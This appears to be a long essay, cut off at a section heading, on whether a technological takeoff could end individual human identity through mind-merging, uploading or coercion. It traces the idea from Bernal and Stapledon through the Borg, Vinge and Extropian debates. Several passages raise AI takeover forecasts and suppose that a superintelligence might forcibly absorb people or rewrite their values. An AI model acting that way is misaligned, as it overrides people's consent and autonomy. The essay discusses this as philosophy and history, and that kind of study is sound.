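# Could a technological takeoff end human individual identity, through merging or coercion?

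## What would it mean for individual identity to end?

As futurists and philosophers discuss it, individual identity would end if technology joined human minds so closely that separate persons ceased to exist. Writers have considered the idea since at least 1929. Some welcome it as a way out of loneliness, selfishness or death, while others treat it as one of the worst futures in science fiction. The process is generally called merging, which means linking minds, human or artificial, until the boundary between them weakens or disappears. A technological takeoff would make the prospect more pressing because it could supply both the tools for merging and a reason to use them.

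### Takeoff, uploading and brain-computer interfaces

A takeoff, also called the singularity or an intelligence explosion, is a period in which machine intelligence, and technology with it, advances far faster than before. The statistician I. J. Good made the core argument in 1965. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set this out as a series of steps ending in superintelligence, which he defined as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. For most purposes, a looser definition is enough: a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. Chalmers made every step conditional,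 because disasters could stop the process, and so could people who decided not to continue it or who actively prevented it.

Newer versions of the argument put more weight on copying. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, only thousands of people do frontier AI research, and software that could do their jobs could run in parallel as the equivalent of millions more, which might compress years of progress into months. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed the work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* replied that records of real AI use inside OpenAI and Google pointed to much slower progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked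 out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that even among people who fear an AI takeover, most thought the extreme risks were a few years away rather than a few months.

The two technologies that matter most for what a takeoff might do to persons are uploading and brain-computer interfaces. Uploading means running a human mind as software. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes the version that many people expect first, in which technicians freeze a brain, record its neurons and their connections layer by layer, and load the result into a computer model. In a slower version, tiny devices replace the neurons one at a time. A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from a brain, writes signals into it, or both. Two such devices, one reading and one writing, could in principle connect one person's brain to another's.

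The main worry about uploading is whether the person survives the procedure, while the worry about linking two brains is whether their owners remain separate people. Both are called "losing one's identity", a phrase that covers at least three different things.

### Numerical identity, separateness and individuality

Numerical identity means being one and the same person at two times, not just a similar one. Chalmers illustrates this with a perfect twin, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself with the same thoughts and the same kind of experiences. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, even if none of his friends ever noticed. Yet the twin would have a private inner life, as Chalmers had, and would hold the same opinions with the same conviction, so the world would contain as much separateness and individuality as before.

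Uploading would make this a practical question. Suppose that a scan copies Dave into a computer and leaves his brain intact. If software can be conscious, there are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and that he keeps the house and the friends. If the scan destroys the brain and only DigiDave wakes up, it is much less clear whether Dave has survived. Theories of personal identity differ on this case. Chalmers leaned towards thinking that Dave survives, but wrote that he would hesitate before trying it himself.

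Separateness is the fact that each person has experiences and a will that no other person shares directly. Imagine two sisters with a link between their brains. When one burns her hand, both feel it. They still vote for different parties, and only one of them believes in God. The sisters have lost at least some of their separateness, because some experiences that used to be private to one now belong to both. But each is still the same person she was before the link, and each still has her own character.

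The philosophers John Danaher and Steve Petersen, in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (2020), give a gentler example. They imagine a grandmother watching a baby's first steps through a parent's eyes, using an exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the brain that works as part of it. The grandmother would not have to adopt the parent's views on raising children. Danaher and Petersen also mention the 19th-century conjoined twins Chang and Eng Bunker, who were physically attached all their lives but seem to have had very different personalities. The case proves little about linked brains, because the twins were joined only in body, but it does show that two characters can stay distinct under extreme closeness.

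Individuality is having a character, values and judgement of one's own. In an imaginary country, ten million adults hold the same opinions, admire the same things and answer every question the same way, though nobody has operated on their brains. They are still separate, because each feels only their own toothache, and they keep their numerical identity, because each is the same person as the day before. Most people would still say that something had gone badly wrong with individuality there. The loss of individuality is also the only one of the three losses that needs no new technology, at least in its milder forms.

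In practice, the losses could happen together. A mind that completely absorbed its members would end their separateness and their individuality at once, and on many views their numerical identity as well. It is still useful to distinguish these losses, because a reassurance about one is easily mistaken for a reassurance about all of them. A promise that an upload will keep its owner's memories, tastes and sense of humour is about individuality, and doesn't address a customer's fear of dying in the scanner. A guarantee that both members of a linked pair will survive leaves open whether one will end up thinking for both. *When two become one*, a paper on the ethics of brain-to-brain interfaces, lists loss of identity and psychological domination as separate harms. That distinction seems right, because the dominated partner could survive and have her own experiences but no longer make any judgements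 of her own.

### How merged is a merged mind?

The three senses describe what a person might lose. Danaher and Petersen propose two scales for measuring how far a group has merged.

Rational unity is the degree to which a group shares beliefs, aims and decisions as one agent would. Phenomenal unity (they write "phenomenological") is the degree to which the members share the same experiences, so that in some sense they see, hear or feel the same thing. A group can be high on one scale and low on the other. Its position on each depends on how much the members share and how long they stay in the shared state, not on the group's size. Any grouping of two or more counts as a "society" in their usage, so a marriage can appear alongside an empire.

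A married couple has fairly high rational unity. Partners may run a household on shared plans for forty years, each adjusting their desires to the other's. They also quarrel, but Danaher and Petersen do not think this undermines the couple's rational unity, since a single person has conflicting desires too and nobody concludes that he is two agents. The couple's phenomenal unity is close to zero, because neither partner feels the other's headaches.

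A company is a similar case, but less unified. It can pursue a policy for decades, even after everyone who drew it up has died. Its staff coordinate on a narrow set of aims at work, but those aims hardly figure in the rest of their lives. Danaher and Petersen count companies as group agents but warn that the rational unity of large groups is often tenuous and temporary. They doubt that whole states are single agents, because citizens disagree so much. They expect that networked sensors and devices could hold larger groups together for longer.

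How much phenomenal and rational unity a pair of linked brains has depends on what the link carries. If it carries taste and touch for an hour, the pair gains some phenomenal unity and almost no rational unity. The sisters with the burnt hand are roughly in this position. If it carries intentions but no sensations, the pair might act as one without feeling anything of each other's experience. An exocortex that worked as a seamless part of both brains would increase both kinds of unity at once.

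The Borg, the *Star Trek* collective that absorbs whole species, are the standard cultural image of the merged mind. They belong near the top of the scale for both rational and phenomenal unity. Danaher and Petersen regard this combination as the only really radical one, and think that people could reach the others by gradual steps from where they are.

People can share opinions without being rationally unified. If the ten million people in the uniform country all want the one house on the hill, they will fight over it. A company whose employees agree only on the delivery date is closer to being a single agent. So a society could lose individuality without becoming much more rationally unified, and a group could become more unified while its members kept their individual characters.

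The phenomenal scale has its own problem, because "the same experience" can mean two things. When a thousand people hear the same music at a concert, they have a thousand similar experiences, one each. In the case of the sisters, the thought was that a single pain belonged to both of them. This is the same distinction between similarity and numerical identity that arose with Chalmers and his twin, and only sharing a numerically identical experience makes people less separate. Danaher and Petersen tend to conflate the two. They suggest, for instance, that people who post photographs and videos of what they have seen are plausibly already increasing their phenomenal unity. That is true if similar experiences count, but if the scale is supposed to track the disappearance of separate persons, sharing photographs does not move anyone along it.

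### Broad and narrow hive minds

Danaher and Petersen also give two senses of a "hivemind society". In the broad sense, individual agents remain but together form a further agent that has some moral significance. By this test, most people already belong to several, such as a marriage, a team or an employer. In the narrow sense, the members have no moral value of their own, because they have dissolved into the collective and cannot be recovered as separate beings. Danaher and Petersen doubt there is a sharp line between the two. They think the difference depends on how far the agents have merged and how far moral concern has moved from the members to the whole.

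In ordinary speech, "hive mind" usually suggests a mind whose members no longer count as separate persons. "Merged mind" is the better term for the wider category of all minds that result from merging, whether or not their members remain distinct. The linked sisters would be part of a merged mind but not a hive mind.

The claim that the two kinds shade into each other matters because Danaher and Petersen, who go on to defend hive minds as possibly desirable, use it to make the narrow kind seem less alien. They argue that people are already in hive minds of a sort, are drifting towards more integrated ones, and so should at least consider going further. The premise is reasonable, but the drift they describe is almost entirely towards better coordination, as in companies, project software and parents texting each other about who will fetch a sick child. Firms have existed for centuries without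 ending any employee's individual identity in the narrow sense. People's progress in acting together is weak evidence that they are coming to feel together, or that anyone would become irrecoverable if they did.

### Choice, pressure and force

How people come to merge matters as well as how far they go. There are three routes, and they call for different evidence.

The simplest is free choice. Danaher and Petersen imagine a Borg-like collective that arrives on Earth and politely invites each person to join, instead of absorbing everyone. Those who decline carry on as before. That last condition matters most, because the choice is free only if people who refuse can still have a tolerable life.

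The condition can also fail under pressure, even when nobody is forced. Chalmers opens his discussion of uploading by saying that people who want to keep up with machines will probably, in the long run, have to give up their biological brains altogether. If the machines, and the people who have joined them, think much faster than everyone else, a person who stays as he is may be unable to earn a living or follow the decisions that govern his life. A takeoff makes this route more serious because it could open the gap within years, leaving little time to build a decent life for those who refuse. In a less obvious form of this route, people may accept a long series of small conveniences, each harmless and freely chosen, and end up in a situation that none of them would have chosen at the start.

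Individual identity could end by force, as when the Borg in *Star Trek* absorb people who have refused to join them. A government, a group of humans who control a superintelligence, or the superintelligence itself might use such force. This need not involve merging in the strict sense, because rewriting people's values against their will could destroy their individuality even if their minds stayed separate.

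Any of the routes could in principle lead to any of the losses, but the combinations differ greatly in how likely and how bad they would be. A couple who choose a link they can switch off have little in common with a population that has to upload to eat, though "merging with technology" describes both. The questions for each route are whether a takeoff could bring people to merge that way, and whether those who did would lose their numerical identity, their separateness, their individuality, or none of them.

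## Where did the idea of merged human minds come from?

The idea of wiring human brains together goes back at least to 1929, when the physicist J. D. Bernal published *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, a short book about the distant future. Bernal was joining a British argument that *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) traces to *Daedalus*, a bestselling 1923 essay in which the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane predicted artificial wombs and genetically improved people. Bernal proposed surgery instead, because he thought that changing heredity would be slow and could never get past the limits of flesh and blood.

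Over the next six decades, nearly everyone who welcomed merging promised that the individual would survive it. But their idea of the individual narrowed from a whole person in 1929 to a collection of memories and abilities by 1993.

### Bernal's compound brain

Bernal began with a physiologist who breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons could keep his brain alive in fresh blood. Since nerve impulses are electrical, they could also attach its nerves to apparatus that sends and receives signals, so that the brain would not be isolated. Bernal, who called his account a fable, imagined that the operation might become the normal second stage of life. People would spend 60 to 120 years dancing, writing poetry and making love in an ordinary body, then live another 300 or perhaps 1,000 years as a brain in a short cylinder, with eyes that looked into periscopes and microscopes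 and a set of limbs like a crustacean's.

The same surgery would also make merging possible. If a surgeon can connect a nerve to an electrical device, the device can pass the signal on to a cell in someone else's brain, by wire or by radio. At first the link would only carry thoughts between people working together. Bernal expected the connections to become more and more permanent, until two or more minds worked as a single organism, which he called a compound brain.

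Bernal did not think that merging minds would erase the individual members. Minds "would always preserve a certain individuality", he wrote, because the network of cells inside each brain would be denser than the network between brains, and because each brain would mostly be busy with its own development. Neither reason supports the word "always", since the first depends on engineering and the second on habit. Someone could add more links between the brains. A few paragraphs later, Bernal himself described the brain spreading out into separate groups of cells, with synthetic parts replacing living ones. In a brain like that, it is hard to say what would keep connections denser within a member than between members, or even where one member would end.

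The main attraction was immortality. A compound brain could replace its members as they died, and each would first pass nearly all its memories and feelings to a common stock. If a compound brain of ten people lost one founder every century and recruited a replacement, all ten founders would be dead after a thousand years, but the compound brain would still remember their childhoods and never have stopped thinking. Bernal said that this would happen "without losing the continuity of the self", but that self is the compound one. Whether a founder has survived depends on whether leaving one's memories to a successor counts as survival, which is another form of the problem of Dave and the destructive scan. Bernal anticipated the complaint that this was only a way of cheating death. He replied that each member would feel part of the whole more completely than the most fanatical believer feels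 part of a sect. That feeling might make dying less frightening, but it does not show that the founder is still alive.

The other attraction was an end to isolation. Bernal wrote that the limits of people's individuality stop them from reaching into another mind, however hard they try. In a compound brain, feelings would pass directly between members and memories would be shared, yet each member would keep its identity and continue to develop. In Danaher and Petersen's terms, this would combine high phenomenal unity with intact individuality. Bernal thought the members would probably not be equals, because some might keep the rest running while others specialised in receiving sensations. He did not treat this as a drawback, though a mind permanently assigned to maintenance would not have much of a life of its own, even if it kept its own experiences.

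In a later chapter Bernal was more hesitant. With such close communication, he wrote, "the very existence of the ego would be impaired for the first time", and members would have to balance their own personality with the corporate one. He compared this to the way sexual desire draws people out of their isolation towards another person, and thought the results might be overwhelming. He also asked whether compound minds would keep combining until only one was left, or would multiply and come into conflict. He leaned towards many minds because of the distances of space, but allowed that much better communications might change the answer.

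Bernal's readers have interpreted him in opposite ways. On 21 December 1929 the *Taranaki Daily News* in New Zealand printed *The Man of the Future*, a review of his book that described science as having "at last abolished [man's] separate individuality". The reviewer reported that linked brains would in time lose their individuality and function as "corporate personalities", and summed up the outcome as negation. In *Compound Brain or General Intellect?*, Popowich (2021) objected from a Marxist standpoint that Bernal had changed too little. Popowich argued that Bernal starts with ready-made individuals and joins them from the outside, so the isolated individual of liberal theory remains in the compound brain. In Popowich's view, individuals are themselves produced by social relations.

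Bernal said plainly that people in a compound brain would not lose their identity, so the newspaper was wrong on that point. It was closer to the truth about where he thought the process might lead, because his chapter on the body ends with a humanity of scattered atoms communicating by radiation, in which consciousness itself may vanish. Popowich has a point about Bernal's starting assumptions, but even if society produces individuals, a close enough link between minds might still end the individuality of people who already exist.

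Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening. In his last chapter, he imagined that perhaps a tenth of the population, mainly scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, would change themselves and leave the others behind. The majority would be comfortable. Rulers who understood psychology could keep them in harmless occupations and in "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". By the time they noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to stop it. If there was not room for both groups, the altered humans would reduce the numbers of the others until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the altered humans had moved into space, they might instead leave the Earth to the others as a human zoo, managed so well that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed.

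Bernal saw two obstacles to such a split. Scientists feel they belong to the rest of humanity, and they need to recruit from it. He expected both to weaken with time. Nobody in his account has to merge, but people who refuse lose any say in the future and may lose their lives.

### Stapledon's persons inside a world-mind

The British philosopher Olaf Stapledon wrote novels in which merged minds have customs, quarrels and wars. Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to *Star Maker* (1937), according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*. His earlier *Last and First Men* (1930) follows eighteen human species over about two billion years, and its chapter *The Last Men* describes the eighteenth, a trillion people living on Neptune.

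The Neptunians' basic unit is a group of ninety-six people belonging to many sub-sexes. Each has a brain organ that does nothing by itself, but together the ninety-six organs form one electromagnetic system that supports a group-mind. Neptunians use telepathy all day for ordinary conversation, but in the group state each member also perceives the world from all ninety-six bodies at once and understands things that nobody can grasp alone. When the state ends, the group-mind stops existing until the next episode, and the members go back to gardening, boating and making fun of each other. Very rarely, the whole population wakes as a single racial mind, and each person sees through every eye on the planet.

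Newcomers can gradually replace every member while the same group-mind continues, as in the compound brain. But Stapledon's promise to the individual is easier to believe than Bernal's because the merging is temporary. People who regularly return to separate lives can compare being merged with being separate and could, in principle, decide not to merge again.

The Last Men put the good of the race above their private wishes "absolutely and without struggle". As individuals they once came into serious conflict with the group-minds they form, but this has become extremely rare because they have learned to trust their merged judgement. Adults who see that they are no longer of service choose to die. The only people in the chapter who refuse the shared life are the crew of an exploration ship, who went half mad on a long voyage through empty space. They draw their curtains against the stars and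 cling to "the sweets of individual life", and the narrator, who is one of the Last Men, treats their refusal as part of the illness. When they are not merged, the Last Men are separate people with hobbies and bad tempers. It is less clear that they still have much judgement of their own, since no healthy person in the chapter dissents.

In Stapledon's *Star Maker*, the narrator, an Englishman, joins a band of telepathic explorers from many worlds who eventually share all their memories and experiences. He imagines a philosophical reader asking whether the explorers have become one individual with a single stream of experience, or are still many individuals with exactly similar experiences. He says that he does not know whether they are still separate in this sense, and suspects the question is meaningless. He is surer that they keep their own personalities, because they still differ in temperament,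 criticise one another and feel affection for one another. He says that they were distinct for the purposes of love, but identical for knowledge and worship.

SF Encyclopedia's *Stapledon, Olaf* describes the novel's ideal as true community, on a small scale between two human lovers and on a large scale in a universe of minded worlds. Stapledon also thought the ideal could go wrong. In the chapter *In Mundane Strife*, a few worlds with a communal mind become obsessed with community itself. They stifle everyone at home who resists the common culture, then take it to other planets. Their missionaries are sincere and at first courteous, but they slowly conclude that their neighbours are blind to the highest values and must change for their own sake, and in the end they attack. Although the narrator prizes merged minds above almost everything, he comes to sympathize with the natives, however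 ignorant and quarrelsome they are.

According to Stapledon, these worlds are more dangerous than a fanatical nation because each has become a single mind, leaving no one who is sane in private. People in a fanatical nation can still be privately sane, so a change of fortune or skilful persuasion may restore the nation to sanity. The lack of private sanity is a better objection to merging than most horror stories offer, because it still applies if the merged mind means well and all its members are happy.

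### The comparison with cells

The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin thought that the right kind of union would preserve individual identity. *The Phenomenon of Man*, written in the late 1930s and published in 1955, after his death, describes evolution as moving towards an ever closer joining of minds. He called the layer of thought around the Earth the noosphere, and the point on which it would converge Omega. His main claim about persons was that union differentiates. Cells become more specialised when they form a body, and people who unite through love would likewise become more fully themselves. He thought the totalitarian movements of his time had the opposite effect because they joined people mechanically, as in an anthill. Bostrom treats Teilhard's global consciousness as the beginning of a religious version of the singularity idea, and says that it has not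 caught on with transhumanists or scientists.

The claim is partly true, since a violinist can do things in an orchestra that she cannot do alone. But cells in a body become different by giving up most of what an independent cell can do. A liver cell is highly distinctive and cannot live by itself. Bernal's maintenance minds could be differentiated in the same way. Teilhard relies on love to protect the person, but he offers little reason to think that every close union would be loving.

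In *Childhood's End* (1953), the British novelist Arthur C. Clarke used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. Aliens called the Overlords have ended war and poverty on Earth. Years later, children begin to dream of distant worlds and to move objects without touching them. Soon all the young children belong to a single mind that neither needs parents nor responds to them. An Overlord explains that the children have no more identity than the cells in a human body. The adults live out their lives or kill themselves, knowing there will be no further generation. The children finally join the Overmind, a vast intelligence without a body, and the Earth is destroyed as they leave.

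Nobody in Clarke's story chooses the merger. The children are too young, the parents have no say, and the Overlords only supervise on the Overmind's behalf. SF Encyclopedia likens the "state of ecstasy" in Bernal's compound brain to the experience of the group minds in Clarke's fiction. The two are alike in that respect, but members of Bernal's compound brain keep their identities, while Clarke's children lose theirs. Clarke tells the story almost entirely from the outside, so readers see what the parents see, a crowd of children with blank faces, and have only the Overlord's word that the children are no longer individuals. The parents have clearly lost them. Even if merging were wonderful for everyone who took part, the people left behind might still mourn them. Bernal hardly considered this possibility, though he did worry that unmodified humans might die out.

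By the late 1980s the comparison with cells had moved from theology and fiction into cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which Valentin Turchin and Cliff Joslyn wrote in October 1989, presents evolution as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which systems join together and a new level of control emerges above them. Cells formed organisms this way, and people formed societies. Turchin and Joslyn expected a later transition to join people's nervous systems directly and create "human super-beings". The journal *Kybernetes* published a version in 1990 as *The Cybernetic Manifesto (Part I)*.

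The two men regarded integration as an evolutionary necessity, but they also thought that individuals' creative freedom drove cultural evolution. They acknowledged that a super-being that suppressed its members' freedom, as totalitarian states do, would therefore stop developing. They compared free creative choice to the metabolism and division of cells, which keep a body alive, and concluded that a super-being would have to preserve it.

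The cell analogy is less helpful than they supposed. A healthy body strictly controls when its cells divide, and cells that escape this control cause cancer. If free choice corresponds to cell division, a super-being would have good reason to limit it. Teilhard used the comparison with cells to argue that merged people would become more themselves, Clarke's Overlord used it to argue that they would have no identity, and Turchin and Joslyn used it to argue that they could stay free. We can't use biology to choose between these conclusions, because a cell presumably has no point of view to lose when it becomes part of a body.

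In August 1993, Turchin, Joslyn and Francis Heylighen wrote Principia Cybernetica Web's *Super- and/or Meta-being(s)*, which leaves open whether an integrated system should count as one being or as a society of beings. It also says that the death of a biological component would no longer mean the death of the whole system, and calls this a way for an individual person to achieve immortality. This argument has the same gap as Bernal's, because a system can outlive its components without preserving any of them.

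### Free integration and the Borg

*The Cybernetic Manifesto* insists that integration can only be voluntary, so Turchin and Joslyn expected only a small part of humanity to join. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated beings who would ultimately control the universe. This arrangement was much like Bernal's earlier human zoo. Nobody would hold the plankton down or connect them against their will, but having to choose between joining and becoming plankton would put people under considerable pressure.

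A few months earlier, in May 1989, the Borg, a merged mind, first appeared on American television in the *Star Trek: The Next Generation* episode "Q Who". In that episode they were mainly interested in other species' technology, and their own infants received implants soon after birth. They began threatening to absorb people against their will a year later, in "The Best of Both Worlds". In that story, the Borg abduct the starship captain Jean-Luc Picard, connect him to their collective and use what he knows against his own fleet.

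Picard's crew get him back, and he is still recognisably himself, though the experience haunts him. In a 1992 episode, a young Borg who is cut off from the others is given the name Hugh and learns to say "I". The Borg are therefore a less complete hive mind than their reputation suggests. At least some of their victims are more like prisoners, whose characters the collective has suppressed but not destroyed. Much of the horror in these episodes comes from force, and would remain if the collective were a conventional empire that took over people's bodies one at a time.

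### From whole minds to fragments

These writers all imagined joining whole minds, but in *Mind Children* (1988) the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined taking minds apart. The book describes uploading minds, after which anyone with access to one could copy it, edit it or combine it with others. Moravec expected people to exchange pieces of themselves until fragments of many minds formed temporary associations of varying size and duration. He thought life, death and identity would then lose their present meanings. He compared the process to sexual reproduction, in which each organism is a temporary combination of genes that will be recombined in the next generation, and to the way people pick up skills and attitudes from one another.

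It then becomes hard even to ask whether the members have survived. A visitor to a compound brain can point at one of the cylinders and ask what has become of the person inside. But suppose that in Moravec's world a woman's knowledge of Portuguese is now in forty minds, her memory of her wedding is in three, and her temper is in none. It would be odd to call her alive, though she did not die on any particular day and most of what she knew is still in use somewhere.

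In March 1993, at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted when this kind of fluid self might arrive. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) cites *Mind Children*, chiefly for its estimates of computer power. Vinge expected superhuman minds to communicate at many different speeds, some far faster than speech or writing. He asked what happens "when pieces of ego can be copied and merged" and when a self can grow or shrink to suit the problem.

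Vinge thought that identity would be threatened in even the most benign future he could imagine, including the identity of someone who never merged with others. A mind that lived forever without growing would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person. An immortal would therefore have to grow, and Vinge wondered what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the person it had once been. He did say that much of what people value need never be lost, but persons are not among his examples, which include knowledge, memory and thought.

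Vinge also doubted that ordinary ethics would still apply, because ideas of good and evil assume isolated, unchanging minds with only narrow links between them. He suggested that later beings might have rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection. Bernal had made a similar observation about dense and sparse networks, as a reason to expect that people would stay distinct. Vinge's suggestion comes close to defining the boundary between two people by bandwidth, which would let an engineer move that boundary by changing the connection.

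### What the sudden takeoff added

Vinge's most influential change was to shorten the timetable. Stapledon had placed the Last Men two billion years in the future, and Vinge cited him as an example of how writers could once set such fantasies millions of years ahead. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought the human era might end a month or two after it arrived, or even a day or two after.

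Vinge could describe such an abrupt change because he handed the research to the superhuman minds of Good's intelligence explosion. Bernal's transformation depends on human surgeons, at least in its early stages, and they would have to learn from their failures. With superhuman researchers, problems that might occupy human brain surgeons for centuries are no longer a good reason to expect a delay. People also wouldn't have generations to try merging a little at a time, live with the results and turn back, as the Last Men could every time a group-mind dissolved.

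A sudden takeoff would also make merging harder to refuse. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He was writing about building superhuman intelligence, but his argument would also apply to merging if merged minds turn out to be more capable than separate ones. Bernal's unmodified majority become irrelevant without noticing, whereas under Vinge's timetable people would notice but have very little time to respond.

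None of this shows that a takeoff would lead people to merge. Vinge inferred merged egos from very fast communication, but gave no argument that superhuman minds would want to merge. Machines might also exchange parts of themselves very quickly while humans remain as separate as they are now. Vinge's case for including humans relied on what he called intelligence amplification, in which networks and interfaces make people more capable until they count as superhuman. He proposed treating a team on a local computer network as a "combination organism", and thought the internet and its users might take humanity into the singularity first.

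Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building an independent AI, since people would take part in the change, but he remained unsure in the essay. Amplifying a few individuals would create what one of his reviewers called a rather sinister elite, with a competitive streak inherited from millions of years of evolution. The egalitarian alternative, in which the internet wakes up together with all of humanity, could also seem like a nightmare. He wrote that, depending on the angle, the new era looked like a place where people could truly know one another or much like the worst case he had been able to imagine. The Extropians and other transhumanists went on to argue about hive minds among themselves, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil became the best-known advocate of merging with machines.

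## How did transhumanists argue about hive minds among themselves?

In the 1990s, much of this argument took place on the email list of the Extropians, a group of futurists centred in California. As transhumanists, they wanted to use technology to take people beyond the limits of human biology. Most were also libertarians who wanted little or no government. Ben Goertzel (2000), an AI researcher who admired their courage but disliked their politics, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* that this combination made them unique. The movement began in 1988 with fifty copies of a magazine called *Extropy*, which the philosopher Max More edited with his friend T. O. Morrow. The email list followed in 1991.

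In *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More set out the group's shared attitudes. He rejected coercion, including coercion for the "good of the whole", and hoped for a society of autonomous agents who coordinated through markets, which is nearly the opposite of the Borg. But he also looked forward to "merging with our intelligent technology in a posthuman synthesis". Because Extropians rejected natural limits on principle and wanted to become posthuman themselves, they had to object to hive minds on grounds of liberty. They could hardly object that hive minds were unnatural or that joining one would change people too much.

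In the 1998 version of the principles, More wrote of "integrating our intelligent technology into ourselves" instead of merging with it. He gave no reason for the change, which may be only stylistic, but the new wording makes it clearer that people would absorb the technology. He also accepted that people might choose to live under restrictive arrangements, such as private communities, so long as they were "free to leave". By that rule, a hive mind would be acceptable if its members had joined willingly and could leave. But someone who had merged completely might no longer be able to want to leave.

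### The Borg on the mailing list

In May 1997 the list discussed the Borg, the hive mind in *Star Trek*, in a thread called "Borg... sounds Swedish". Dan Hook thought the Borg were a great evolutionary step, and that each drone might still feel like an individual, only with far more resources. One contributor accepted that such a person might gradually scrap every part of his old self as no longer useful, but welcomed the Borg anyway. Patrick Wilken (1997) was disgusted by the Borg, who looked to him like "old-fashioned communists" and had no place in a future that was supposed to bring anarcho-capitalism, a market society without a state. Another member called them the ultimate criminals because they steal bodies and minds as well as objects.

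Calling the Borg thieves or communists doesn't explain what would be wrong with a hive mind of consenting adults. The charge of theft is about how the Borg recruit, so it wouldn't apply if every member had volunteered. Communism describes how they live, and a consistent libertarian wouldn't object to a commune that people join freely.

Anders Sandberg (1997), a Swedish member of the list, replied that the Borg might be conquerors just because the show needed an enemy. He thought a real collective might be very cautious about new members, since one unscreened mind could upset its internal structure. He had already questioned the assumption that a hive mind must contain only one consciousness. He saw fully independent individuals and a single distributed mind as two ends of a continuum, and thought minds would move along it as they exchanged more information per second.

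He doubted that complete unity would be best. If bandwidth is limited, broadcasting every thought wastes it, so members would keep some thoughts to themselves. He used this to explain why off-duty drones on *Star Trek* stand in niches, where they could plug into the ship and merge fully. Drones walking around would have a slower connection and be less integrated, which might explain their inefficiency. He thought their blank faces made sense too, since drones don't need to smile when all the others already know they are amused.

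This is a reason to expect some privacy in a hive mind, but only if bandwidth is scarce, because a collective with plenty of it would not need to leave its members any thoughts of their own. Sandberg also suggested that members need not fear death if they had backups or were copies of one another, which assumes an answer to the problem of Dave and his upload.

By January 1999 some members feared the singularity in much the same way. Chris Wolcomb called it a direct assault on his freedom, because people who built superhuman AI would leave him to be assimilated or weeded out. He proposed an Anti-Singularity Party that would "fight tyranny with tyranny". Sandberg (1999), replying in the thread "Singularity: Just Say No!", had some sympathy but thought that using force to prevent force was notoriously tricky. He suggested that people should enhance themselves until they could resist. If enough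 people did, absorbing them might not be worth the effort. He admitted that this depended on how intelligence scales, and that nobody on the list had any idea how it does. If one huge mind turned out to be far more capable than a thousand smaller ones with the same total resources, this kind of self-defence would fail.

Sandberg also thought the list had a bad habit of treating the singularity as "some kind of omnipotent borganism lurking beyond 2020" rather than as a process like the industrial revolution. "Borganism" was the Extropians' word for a hive mind. The next day he called it ironic that people kept proposing borganisms, because they seemed harder to build than enhanced individuals. He wrote that people in some sense "are borganisms already", since a human mind consists of semi-independent brain systems. But evolution had shaped each mind to be individual, so he thought extending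 one would probably be easier than usefully connecting several.

Another member took the comparison further, imagining reptilian minds horrified that a mammalian cortex would one day dominate them. They might expect to lose their reptilian individuality. But humans, who have both layers, can see that the newer one brought more understanding and a fuller experience. The member suggested that people who dread becoming part of a larger mind may be making the same mistake.

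The comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because only the integrated mind can judge the change, and it naturally approves of its own existence. No reptile went through the change either, since the cortex evolved over millions of years and every animal was born with the brain it had, whereas a person who joins a merged mind exists beforehand and has something to lose. If the comparison did hold, a person in the merged mind would be like the brainstem, which keeps its owner alive but plays no part in deciding where she lives or whom she marries. The member who proposed the comparison acknowledged that some people would regard such a change as the death of the person they are today. His only reply was that the future will bring major changes and people should welcome the opportunities.

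In a May 1999 thread on property rights, participants discussed what to call a society of borganisms. Billy Brown said that each borganism would act like a single individual with many bodies, so together they could adopt any system from a pure free market to absolute collectivism. Sandberg imagined some of them insisting on their individual rights as borganisms, including a hive mind devoted to the individualist novelist Ayn Rand: "We are Ayn of Rand, resistance is futile". Darin Sunley recalled a dialogue by Douglas Hofstadter in which an ant colony is a fervent libertarian, though its ants are selfless. He added that the Soviet Union, arguably a nasty early borganism, had also been keen on its own sovereignty. Sandberg replied that anthills are a good example of spontaneous order, since nobody plans them.

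A collective's freedom does not protect its members, as the Soviet Union showed. When Michael Lorrey asked whether a borganism made entirely of individualists would be mentally ill, Sandberg replied that it could be healthy if the good of the individuals was the same as the good of the group. A group can meet that condition by serving the aims its members already have, or by altering the members until they want whatever the group wants. The second might be easier for a collective with direct access to their minds.

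Robert Owen (1999) asked why anyone would want to submerge their individuality in a collective, and found an answer in Sandberg's writing. Sandberg wanted to learn calligraphy, compose symphonies, explore the universe, and study medicine and theoretical physics, but could not fit it all into one life. He proposed becoming a "copy-clan", a group of individuals derived from himself and linked so that they could freely share skills and experiences. Sandberg seems to have wanted to expand his self, whereas Bernal had hoped that merging would free people from the isolation of the self.

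### Sandberg's "We, Borg"

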